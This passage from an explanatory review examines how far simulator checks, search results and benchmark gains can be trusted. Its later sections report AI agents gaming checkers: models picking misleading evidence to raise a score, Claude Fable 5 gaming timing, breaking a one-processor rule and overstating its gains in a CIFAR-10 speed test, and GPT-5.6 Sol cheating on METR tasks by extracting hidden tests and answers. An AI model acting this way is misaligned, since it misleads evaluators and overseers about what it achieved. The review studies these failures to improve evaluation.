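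Weston and colleagues know the true properties because the "real" plate is also a simulation. This simulation uses steps four times finer in space and time, and includes the extra physics when a task requires it.

They score each range with the *interval score*:

$$IS = (u - l) + \frac{2}{0.05}(l - y)_+ + \frac{2}{0.05}(y - u)_+.$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the base-10 logarithms of the ends of the range, and $y$ is the logarithm of the true value. The subscript $+$ means that a negative number counts as zero. The score is the range's width plus 40 times any gap between the range and the true value. Lower scores are better. For a true conductivity of 0.70 watts per metre per kelvin, the score works out as follows.

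| Reported range | Width | Distance missed | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | 0.602 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80–1.75 | 0.340 | 0.058 | 0.340 + 40 × 0.058 = 2.66 |
| 1.15–1.25 | 0.036 | 0.216 | 0.036 + 40 × 0.216 = 8.66 |

The factor of 40 gives the agent a reason to report its range honestly. Moving one end of the range outwards by a small amount adds that amount to the score, but subtracts 40 times as much if the true value lies beyond that end. These effects balance when the chance of that is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. With 2.5% at each end, the best range is the one that the agent believes has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

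A simpler measure is *coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside the reported ranges. An agent that reports its uncertainty accurately should score about 95%. Coverage does not measure how precise the ranges are. If the true value is 0.70, the ranges 0.68–0.72 and 0.35–1.40 count equally.

### What the nine models did

Each model attempted 93 held-out tasks three times, for 2,511 runs in total. When the physics was right, the current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra almost always succeeded. They refined coarse grids, handled weak data and picked the correct simulator from a menu. The table covers the 38 tasks in which physics was missing and no correct simulator was available. The models ran at their default settings except in the last column.

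| Model | Coverage | Named the missing effect | Ran a weak-heating experiment | Used one dataset for the final answer | Coverage at the highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 42% | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 7% | 19% | 90% |
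| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 3% | 17% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 14% | 31% | 28% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 0% | 28% | 1% | 17% |

Astra and Fable succeeded without reporting wide ranges. Astra's median error was about 0.2%, compared with about 17% for Opus, and its ranges were similar to Opus's or narrower.

The agent could usually have found evidence of the problem in the errors of its own fit. In one example with a glued joint, the best fit looks nearly perfect on a graph, but the conductivity is 12% too low and the leftover errors form a pattern up to 25 times the size of the noise. In the median case, Opus based its answer on a fit whose errors were 21 times the noise. Frochte and Schmidt similarly found that in 39 of 58 failed runs on simulated devices, the agent submitted a model that missed the required accuracy even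 on the data used to fit it. The instructions had not stated the required accuracy, and more models passed in a follow-up that did state it.

### Finding conditions where the simulator works

Astra and Fable looked for experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered. In one development task, the true conductivity was 0.70 at room temperature and rose as the plate got hotter, but the simulator treated it as constant. Opus ran only experiments that heated the plate strongly, and reported a range of 0.80–1.75. Astra also ran experiments that heated it gently, and reported 0.68–0.72. Opus could have done much better with the information it had, because a straight line through its two fits gives 0.71 for an unheated plate.

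Other flaws require different experiments. A short experiment can end before much heat escapes through the sides. With thermometers inside the plate, the agent can locate a joint and then measure the conductivity on either side of it.

Astra then usually discarded the data that the simulator could not explain. The data it kept agreed with the simulator to within about 1.4 times the noise. The agent could not see the true value, so it could not have deliberately chosen datasets to match it.

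Running a gentle experiment was not enough without this last step. Sonnet 5.5 ran one in 48 of its runs, but in 37 of those it still based its answer on data the simulator did not fit.

Identifying the missing effect was also not enough to ensure accurate ranges. When Opus identified it correctly, 77% of its ranges contained the true value, compared with 82% for Astra even when Astra did not identify it. In the tasks where the missing effect was heat loss through the sides, Astra named it in only 1 of 33 runs, yet 85% of its ranges contained the true value. A grader that rewarded correct explanations would therefore miss much of what made the measurements accurate.

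### Hints and extra reasoning

Weston and colleagues tried three hints on the Claude 5.5 models. One was a warning that the simulator might be wrong, with an instruction for the agent to widen its ranges accordingly. It made no detectable difference. General advice about good scientific practice helped only Opus, and only slightly.

The third hint, which described Astra's strategy, improved interval scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but overall coverage rose by at most 7 percentage points. The estimates moved closer to the true values, but the ranges also narrowed, so many still missed those values. The hint worked best where one simple action was enough. When conductivity changed with temperature, Opus's coverage rose from 73% to 98%, but the hint barely helped with joints and did not help with side losses. Weston and colleagues had written the hint after studying Astra's runs on the same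 tasks, so they repeated the experiment on new tasks and found similar gains.

Extra reasoning helped the Claude 5.5 models much more. At its second-highest setting, Opus reached 97% coverage, and its interval score was 28 times better than at its default. It wrote a median of 47,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, compared with 3,300 for Astra at its default. Opus's approach also differed from Astra's. Opus still seldom ran gentle experiments but became much better at deciding which of its existing data to trust.

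Length alone does not explain the improvement. Qwen wrote about 70,000 tokens per run and still had 38% coverage. Higher reasoning settings did not detectably improve interval scores for the older and open-weight models on which Weston and colleagues tried them. But Fable does need its long default reasoning, since its coverage fell to 80% at the lowest setting.

### Why predictions stayed good

The current Claude models and Astra predicted the extra experiment within their stated range every time, even when the properties they reported were wrong. The glued joint shows how this can happen. Once the temperatures settle, a heat flow $q$ through a plate of thickness $L$ with a joint of thermal resistance $R$ produces a temperature difference of

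$$q\left(\frac{L}{k} + R\right).$$

A simulator without the joint can produce the same difference by using a lower conductivity. If the joint adds 14% to the plate's resistance, a conductivity 12% below the true one compensates exactly. That lower value also gives the right difference at three times the power, because the whole expression for the difference is proportional to $q$. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) describes how plain fitting generally forces the parameters to compensate for errors in the model's structure. Parameter changes compensate less exactly for the other flaws, so the width of the prediction ranges may also have helped.

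The wrong conductivity causes errors when someone uses it to design something else, such as a thicker part with no joint. The heart model failed for a similar reason. Its errors cancelled at both heart rates, but not after a drug changed one of the currents.

### How far the result extends

SciResearch-Eval covers only one type of measurement, and the heated plate is simulated. Weston and colleagues checked their simulators against exact solutions, so large calculation errors are unlikely. But the hidden flaws are drawn from a short list of well-known ones, and the noise is random and well behaved. A real laboratory might have a drifting thermometer or several small flaws at once. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so the results do not show whether Astra or Fable does better than an experienced experimenter.

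When conductivity changes with temperature, an agent could reasonably report an average instead of the room-temperature value, and some tasks left it unclear which was wanted. This ambiguity does not explain the failures, because Opus reached only 66% coverage in a group of tasks with explicit instructions to report the plate's actual physical properties.

The successful strategy also requires running an experiment in which the simulator is accurate, such as gentle heating. An agent that screens crystals with DFT and makes no measurements cannot run such an experiment.

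Some evidence comes from a second field, the design of computer systems that run language models. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to choose among designs for these systems. They altered one calculation in a simulator, for example by ignoring that several data transfers share a network connection. They then built 29 pairs of problems. Both problems in a pair have the same flaw and the same recommendation from the simulator, but the recommendation is right in only one, so always following the simulator scores 50%.

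Astra scored 95% and GPT-6.1 Sol 86%, while the other 11 models scored between 49% and 67%. About a quarter of the answers that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. Some kept a bad recommendation, and others rejected a good one because the simulator was imperfect.

Telling a model to inspect the simulator's code had mixed effects. With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the flaw in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112 without it. It made 25 more correct choices when the recommendation was wrong, but 16 fewer when it was right. The instruction may have made the model more likely to reject any recommendation, since it implied that something was wrong. As in SciResearch-Eval, the correct answers come from another simulator, and Hwang and colleagues did not test whether the better choices would run faster on real hardware.

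## What does a pass mean after a long search for one?

After a long search, a pass is weaker evidence than you would expect from the checker's error rates. If good candidates are rare, most passes may be false positives. The candidate with the highest score is also likely to be one that the checker overrated. Both problems arise even without reward hacking, which exploits the checker and can do much more damage.

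### When good candidates are rare

Suppose a search produces a million candidates, of which 1% are good. The checker passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. That makes 9,000 true passes and 49,500 false ones, so only 15% of the passes are good. In general, if a share $b$ of the candidates is good, and the checker passes a share $s$ of the good ones and a share $f$ of the bad ones, the share of passes that are good is

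$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}.$$

The answer depends heavily on $b$, the *base rate*.

| Base rate | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

The check is still useful. At a base rate of 1%, a laboratory that picks at random from the passes finds a good candidate 15 times as often as one that picks at random from the original million. But someone who hears that the checker wrongly passes only 5% of bad candidates could easily assume that a candidate that passes has a 95% chance of being good, when the chance is about 15%.

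A checker that caught every good candidate would raise the share of passes that are correct only from 15% to 17%, because most passes would still come from the much larger number of bad candidates. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 65%. A better generator also helps by raising the base rate, the proportion of candidates that are good. Researchers seldom know the base rate, because measuring it means testing a random sample of candidates, most of which will fail.

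### The winner's curse

Many searches report only the candidate with the highest score. Suppose each candidate has a true value $G$, the checker makes an independent error $E$, and the score is $M = G + E$. Both $G$ and $E$ follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a candidate scores $M$, how much of that is real? Value and error have the same distribution, so each accounts on average for half of the score:

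$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M] = \frac{M}{2}.$$

The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million averages about 4.9.

| Candidates searched | Highest score | Expected true value of the winner | Expected true value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
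| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A longer search finds a better candidate, but the candidate's score also overstates its value by more. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the idea through management research, where it is called "post-decision surprise" and "the optimizer's curse". The curse also affects researchers who train a model with several random seeds and report the best run.

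A pass mark has a similar effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that repeatedly change themselves and keep any change that appears to help. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount $e$, and the measurement has random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $e$. The change will appear to help about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measurement is too high by $1.53e$ on average. The system then records an average gain of about $0.5e$, although the change made it worse by $e$.

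If the error is random noise, measuring the winner again gives an unbiased result. In the example above, a second measurement of the best of a million would average 3.4. Repeating a DFT calculation doesn't help, because it gives the same energy each time. The second check has to make different errors, which is why the GNoME team recalculated some of its discoveries with another functional.

The usual accuracy figures don't show how much selection will distort the result. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) measured the performance of all 576 versions of a classifier, then trained surrogate models to predict it. Two surrogates looked about equally reliable on randomly chosen versions, with one overrating 24.7% of them by more than the allowed margin and the other 25.2%. But when each surrogate picked the best of 1,000 random draws, the first never overrated its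 pick by that much and the second always did, because the second's errors fell among the candidates it ranked highest.

In another of their tests, a surrogate trained only on the worse half of the candidates predicted a score of 0.43 for the candidate it ranked highest, which actually scored 0.34. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines the reasons that published studies give for trusting a model's estimate of how well a chosen policy will work. These include the model's accuracy, stability and calibration, and the use of separate data to train it. None rules out a spurious gain, even when the data come from a randomised trial.

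### When large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a *heavy-tailed* one. When errors are heavy-tailed, a longer search can stop helping.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score. A search of 100 candidates will almost always miss the bug. A search of a million will find about 100 candidates that trigger it, and all of them will beat the best ordinary score of 6.9. The winner is the highest-scoring of those 100, so its expected true value is 1.8, the same as after a search of 100 candidates. If the bugs vary widely in size, the winner is the candidate with the biggest bug, and its true value is on average no higher than that of a candidate picked at random.

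Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If the errors have heavy enough tails compared with the true values, the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average keeps rising. Both proofs assume that a candidate's error is independent of its true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the result depends on the tails, and they distinguish cases in which optimizing the measure further is useless from those in which it is harmful.

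Experiments have to show which case applies in a given field. In drug discovery, longer searches seem to have found better compounds so far. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger search found about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and laboratory tests of its hits found more potent compounds. Molecules with better scores also succeeded more often in the laboratory. The comparison is weak because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search, but *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites other studies with similar results. Rare, large errors are still a risk. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* warns that larger libraries are more likely to contain molecules that score well only because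 of weaknesses in the docking program.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the winner's curse again. For example, the crystals that a surrogate model ranks as most stable are on average less stable than it predicts. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both can be right, because the correction fixes the expected score but doesn't identify the errors. A researcher who knows how large the errors usually are can halve the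 winner's score, as in the example above, and avoid disappointment, but still can't tell which of the high-scoring candidates were overrated.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a search reaches unusual candidates for which the proxy no longer tracks the target. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied this with aircraft wings. Its optimisers adjusted 38 numbers that describe a wing's shape to find designs with high lift relative to drag. A surrogate model estimates this ratio in about a second, while the full airflow simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours. One method made 4,096 surrogate predictions, then ran its 32 best designs through the full simulation. The simulation returned a valid score for 0%, 26% or 37% of them, depending on how much lift the wing had to produce.

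Across the whole study, about two-thirds of the failures happened because the program could not build a valid grid around the wing, though it built grids for 999 of 1,000 wings that had worked before. The surrogate had been trained only on successful simulations. But the failed wings are not necessarily bad. Another program might be able to simulate them, and the designs that did return a score were among the best in the study.

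A clearer case comes from chemistry, where *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) discusses a common test score based on how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. A very long chain of carbon atoms scores very high, although such chains are unlikely in the training data.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the target. For example, a program can trim a toxic molecule until its molecular weight is suitable for a medicine, but the molecule may still be just as toxic.

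*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the measure. An AI agent fits this description if it tries to maximise its number of discoveries and so submits one crystal 58 times, as in Material Discovery Bench.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. This objection helps separate selection error from reward hacking. If a chemist scores a fixed list of molecules once and takes the top one, any overrating is selection error, because the molecules couldn't have been adjusted to fit the checker's mistakes. Reward hacking requires a search that changes the candidates, or the evidence about them, in response to the score. In practice, it can be hard to tell which has happened.

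### Molecules designed to please a model

In 2019 Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues tested whether programs that design molecules exploit the models that score them. Their paper, *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, uses three datasets of between 667 and 842 molecules. Each dataset records which molecules are active against a particular protein. They split each one in half and trained three classifiers of the same type:

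- an optimisation model, trained on the first half, whose score the design programs tried to raise
- a model control, trained on the same half with a different random seed
- a data control, trained on the other half

If the new molecules were active, all three models should have given them high scores. The optimisation score rose during the search, but the two control scores ended much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting quirks of the first model or its training data. They recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

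GuacaMol, a standard benchmark for molecule generators, counts even a slightly altered molecule as new. A trivial program that inserts a carbon atom into known molecules therefore outscored every model but one.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, challenged the conclusion about exploitation. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training, added close variants of them, and compared the models' scores on this set. For the protein EGFR, even the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. The models' scores for high-scoring molecules therefore already differed before any search began, and the gap during the search was no larger than this difference would predict.

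They then built two tasks in which the models agreed on the held-out molecules, and the gap largely disappeared. They also started each search from molecules similar to the models' training data, which may explain part of the improvement. But much of what had looked like reward hacking was probably selection error, made worse by small, noisy datasets. The EGFR dataset contained only 40 active molecules.

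Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the programs may still have exploited the models to some extent. They also found that, even when the models agreed, some of the new molecules were poor candidates for drugs because they had long chains with bonds between sulphur atoms, or the same ring repeated several times. The score measured only predicted activity, so it did not penalise such structures. Both studies compared models with other models, so they did not establish how many of the molecules would have worked in a laboratory.

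More recent reviews still treat the problem as unsolved. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* lists reward hacking among the risks of designing molecules to raise a score. *Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design* recommends generating a varied set of high-scoring molecules, so that a single error in the model is less likely to spoil them all.

### Choosing the evidence after seeing the verdict

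An AI agent can also get a wrong answer past a checker that looks sound by choosing which evidence to submit. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) calls this *evidence-view gaming*.

The checker tries to identify the equation that produced a simulation, such as one of a substance that drifts and spreads. It tests all 92 combinations of one, two or three terms from a library of eight possible terms. It then returns the equation, reports that the library lacks a necessary term, or returns "inconclusive".

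The checker uses a numerical summary of the simulation. A program makes the summary by multiplying the data by a set of waves, called test functions, and adding up the results over space and time. The agent can choose 7, 13 or 25 points in time and two, three, four or five test functions, which gives 12 permitted summaries. It cannot change the simulation, the library or the checker.

Some of these summaries are much worse than others. The fastest wave completes two and a half cycles, and seven points are too few to follow it, so the total is inaccurate. The checker counts this error as a mismatch between the equation and the data.

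Oikonomou and Raonic gave each summary a score that rewards decisive results. Leaving out a tiny penalty for extra time points, it is

$$R = 10q + m,$$

where $q$ is 1 for a definite verdict and 0 for an inconclusive one, and $m$ is a margin. When the checker identifies an equation, a better fit gives a higher margin, up to a limit of 1. When it rejects the library, the margin is $\rho/0.20 - 1$, up to a limit of 4, where $\rho$ measures how badly the best equation fits.

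In one case the library contained the true equation. With 25 time points and two test functions, the checker identified it correctly, for a score of 10.87. With seven time points and five test functions, the fit was terrible ($\rho = 0.953$), and the checker wrongly rejected the library. That summary scored

$$10 + \frac{0.953}{0.20} - 1 \approx 13.77.$$

In 1,500 of the main test's 1,800 cases, the library contained all the right terms. In the other 300, it lacked one. When a simple program always chose the summary with the highest score, the checker rejected the library every time. The rejection was correct only in the 300 cases where a term was missing.

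A coarse summary can mislead the checker through ordinary numerical error, even if nobody is trying to raise a score. But choosing the summary by score produced a false rejection in all 1,500 cases, while the counts for the individual summaries imply that choosing one at random would have done so in only about 12% of them.

### How the wording of the goal changed the choice

Oikonomou and Raonic also asked three Claude models, all since superseded, to choose a summary. The models could see the verdict and score for each of the 12 summaries. The table shows how many of their choices led to a wrong verdict in 180 cases where the library was complete.

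| Instruction | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Be decisive | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Maximise the score | 174 | 144 | 102 |
| Report missing physics | 179 | 180 | 180 |

The models could usually recognise the bad summary. When asked which summary was least trustworthy, Opus named the one with seven time points and five test functions in 188 of 216 cases. In those 188 cases, it chose that summary twice when told to be accurate and 175 times when told to report missing physics. This doesn't show that Opus intended to deceive, because it was asked about trust and asked to choose a summary in separate calls. The instruction to report missing physics is also practically a request for a summary that leads to that verdict.

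The instruction to maximise the score is more revealing because it doesn't specify which verdict to reach. In an earlier test with 24 cases, the model that followed it better reached wrong verdicts more often. The small model Qwen2.5-7B rarely found the highest-scoring summary, and 22 of its choices led to correct verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all 20 of its valid answers, and 16 of those led to wrong verdicts.

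### Requiring several summaries to agree

As a safeguard, Oikonomou and Raonic required agreement between four summaries with the same number of time points but two, three, four and five test functions respectively. All four must lead to the same definite verdict and, if they identify an equation, the same terms. If no group of four agrees, the result is inconclusive. They compared this rule with always using the most detailed summary, with 25 time points and five test functions. They also tried all three methods on simulations of two reacting substances from the public PDEBench collection.

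| Test | How the summary is chosen | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (1,800 cases) | Highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 |
| | Four summaries agree | 1,435 | 3 | 362 |
| | Always the most detailed | 1,442 | 41 | 317 |
| PDEBench (900 cases) | Highest score | 828 | 72 | 0 |
| | Four summaries agree | 645 | 0 | 255 |
| | Always the most detailed | 900 | 0 | 0 |

In the main test, the agreement rule almost eliminated wrong verdicts but gave a definite answer in only 80% of cases. Always using the most detailed summary gave definite answers in slightly more cases but made more errors. On PDEBench, the most detailed summary gave the right verdict in every case, while the agreement rule left 28% undecided. Always using the most detailed summary is also simpler, and researchers can commit to it before they see any verdict. Oikonomou and Raonic conclude that evidence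 cannot be enough to establish a claim if an agent chose that evidence after seeing the verdict it gave.

Most of the 72 errors on PDEBench were of the opposite kind. In 69 of them, the checker accepted an equation that lacked diffusion. These wrong equations typically fitted the chosen summary better than the right equation fitted the most detailed summary, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the error. The 69 cases come from only 23 simulations, each tested at three noise levels.

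Part of the problem was that bad fits got the highest scores. Oikonomou and Raonic later tried other values for two of the score's constants, and the best values reduced the wrong verdicts from all 180 cases to 13. A better score would therefore prevent most of the errors.

The agreement rule also depends on a sound checker and clean data. Of four planned tests on other kinds of data, only PDEBench met the conditions for a fair trial. In one of the others, the checker was often wrong even with high-resolution evidence, and the rule accepted 6,761 wrong verdicts in 11,000 cases where the library was complete. The four summaries come from the same simulation, so they can share an error and agree on the wrong answer. Noise makes this more likely. The main test used at most 0.5% noise, but in a separate test of 240 cases, the rule gave 18 wrong verdicts at 1% noise and 155 at 5%.

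## What does a gain on a machine-learning benchmark show?

A benchmark gain shows that one method scored higher than another on a particular set of test cases, but not why. The gain can come from a better idea, or from luck, extra computing power, poor tuning of the other method or leaked answers.

Machine-learning researchers rely on benchmark gains because they have few other ways to check an idea. A materials scientist can use DFT to estimate whether a crystal is stable, but there is no simulator for testing whether an idea for training neural networks is good. A test score is easy to obtain, and other groups can compare it with their own. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for AI systems that carry out research. Checking a new finding properly takes a lot of resources, so evaluators rely on a language model's opinion of the paper or on a single leaderboard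 score.

Machine-learning researchers have one advantage over materials scientists because they test their ideas in real training runs rather than simulations. But the runs are usually small and the tests narrow. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models make 153 attempts to speed up the training of a small language model by improving its optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network's weights. Some attempts lasted eight days on eight processors. The company is still not strongly convinced that the resulting methods would work at larger scale.

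### Gains from chance

Suppose an old method answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and a new one answers 410, a gain of 2 percentage points. The 500 questions are a sample of all the questions the benchmark's designers could have asked. For a method with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. If each method had answered a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and a gain of 2 would mean very little.

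Usually both methods answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Only the questions on which they disagree then matter. If the new method gets $b$ questions right that the old one got wrong, and loses $c$ that the old one got right, the standard error of the gain is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. With 30 won and 20 lost, it is 1.4 points, so chance could easily explain the gain. With 12 won and 2 lost, it is 0.7 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Both cases give the same two percentages, so a paper that reports only the percentages leaves out what readers need.

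Training adds more randomness. A network starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, both set by a number called the seed. Suppose the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of 20 runs is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so it beats the average run by

$$1.87 \times 0.3 \approx 0.56$$

points, although nothing about the method has changed. This is the winner's curse again. Reporting the average of the 20 runs removes the bias and has a standard error of only 0.07 points. But more seeds do nothing about the choice of questions, which still leaves the score uncertain by 1.8 points.

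### Gains from something other than the idea

Some gains persist in repeated runs, but researchers attribute them to the wrong cause. A common real cause is an untuned baseline. Researchers may spend weeks tuning their own method but copy the rival's settings from an old paper. If the two methods are otherwise equal and tuning would add a point to either score, the tuned method will score a point higher.

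Extra computing power can have a similar effect. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with 60% accuracy, and it answers each question five times with independent errors, the majority answer is right 68% of the time. In practice the answers share errors, so the gain is usually smaller. Even so, a new method that uses the majority of five answers should be compared with an old method that does the same.

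Test questions can also leak into the training data. If a model has seen 10% of the questions and now answers all of those correctly, a score of 80% becomes 82%.

Leakage can also happen gradually, when researchers reuse one test set. For example, they might test 20 useless changes to a method on the same 500 questions. Each change alters 50 answers, and each altered answer is equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The most successful change will appear to add about 2.6 percentage points, but the gain will vanish on new questions. This can happen even if each research group tests only one change, because hundreds of groups may use the same benchmark and those that see a gain are more likely to publish.

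### Automated papers

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, was an early system to automate research from the idea to the finished paper. Sakana introduced it in 2024 and a second version in 2025, and published an account of both in *Nature* in March 2026. In that account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) say they chose machine learning because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

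The original version starts from human-written code for a simple training run on a standard benchmark, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. It proposes variations, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches the literature for similar work. It then edits the code, runs up to five experiments and writes a paper. The later version writes its own starting code and explores many variants of an experiment in parallel, building on the most promising.

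With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers from the later version to a 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. People had selected the most promising outputs at each stage but had not edited the papers. Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

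Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer, which they tested on papers that a conference had already accepted or rejected. They compared its results with figures for human reviewers at a different conference.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, on 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

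Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The two scores are equal, but the errors are reversed. The automated reviewer would pass about half of the papers the conference rejected, which is a serious weakness in a checker for a system that can write papers in bulk. The finding that newer language models write better papers depends on this reviewer's scores, so it is itself a benchmark gain, though the trend may well be real.

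### A speed record

In a 2026 test, three language models tried to beat a speed record for training a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using one A100 graphics processor. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all since superseded, each had five runs of up to 100 million tokens, with no internet access.

Fable started from the record program, which took 1.98 seconds. Its best run added progressive resizing, in which the network trains first on images of 24 × 24 pixels, then 28 × 28, and finally on the full 32 × 32. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the full ones, so the early steps take much less computation. The technique is common elsewhere in image classification, but nobody had used it in the public series of CIFAR-10 records. Four of Fable's five runs used some form of it.

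During the test, the scoring program scored Fable's improvement at 22.0%. The testers then audited its best program, removed the changes that exploited the timing, and ran the rest 200 times. The remaining improvement was 7.6%.

| What the time includes | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Record program | 1.978 |
| Fable's legitimate changes | 1.828 |
| Also preparing the images before the clock starts | 1.766 |
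| Also picking out faster machines | 1.726 |

Fable's program also paused for 60 seconds before the clock started to let the processor cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds. Another run moved to two processors, although the task allowed only one. Fable called its search for fast machines a "machine lottery", and this search works the same way as picking a lucky seed.

In its commentary, Fable used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm or the low-level code, so it seems to have distinguished them from the tricks. It often turned to the tricks after it had declared the work finished and received an automatic message to keep improving. Its reports were also unreliable. One run started at about 2.17 seconds and achieved almost no real speed-up, but in the final report Fable described a drop from about 12 seconds to 1.88 and took credit for features of the program it had been given.

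Opus and GPT-5.5 could not improve the record program, so the testers gave them an older one that takes 2.59 seconds. The scoring program measured gains of about 23% for both models, again including some gaming. The testers attribute most of these gains to shorter training. They had lengthened the training schedule to 10.5 passes through the data so that the program would reach 94% reliably, and the models cut it to between 9 and 9.75. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from tuning a baseline that the testers had not tuned.

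### One model, three time horizons

In the CIFAR-10 test, an audit could separate the real gain from the gaming. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had less success doing this with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR uses a set of software tasks to measure a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it.

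GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

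| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three rows use the same runs, yet the estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. Excluding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible choice for measuring what the model did within the rules, but a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

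### Benchmarks built on simulators

Fields that have simulators often rely on benchmark gains too. On Matbench Discovery, developers compete to predict which crystals are stable according to density functional theory (DFT), and the choice of score affects which model ranks highest.

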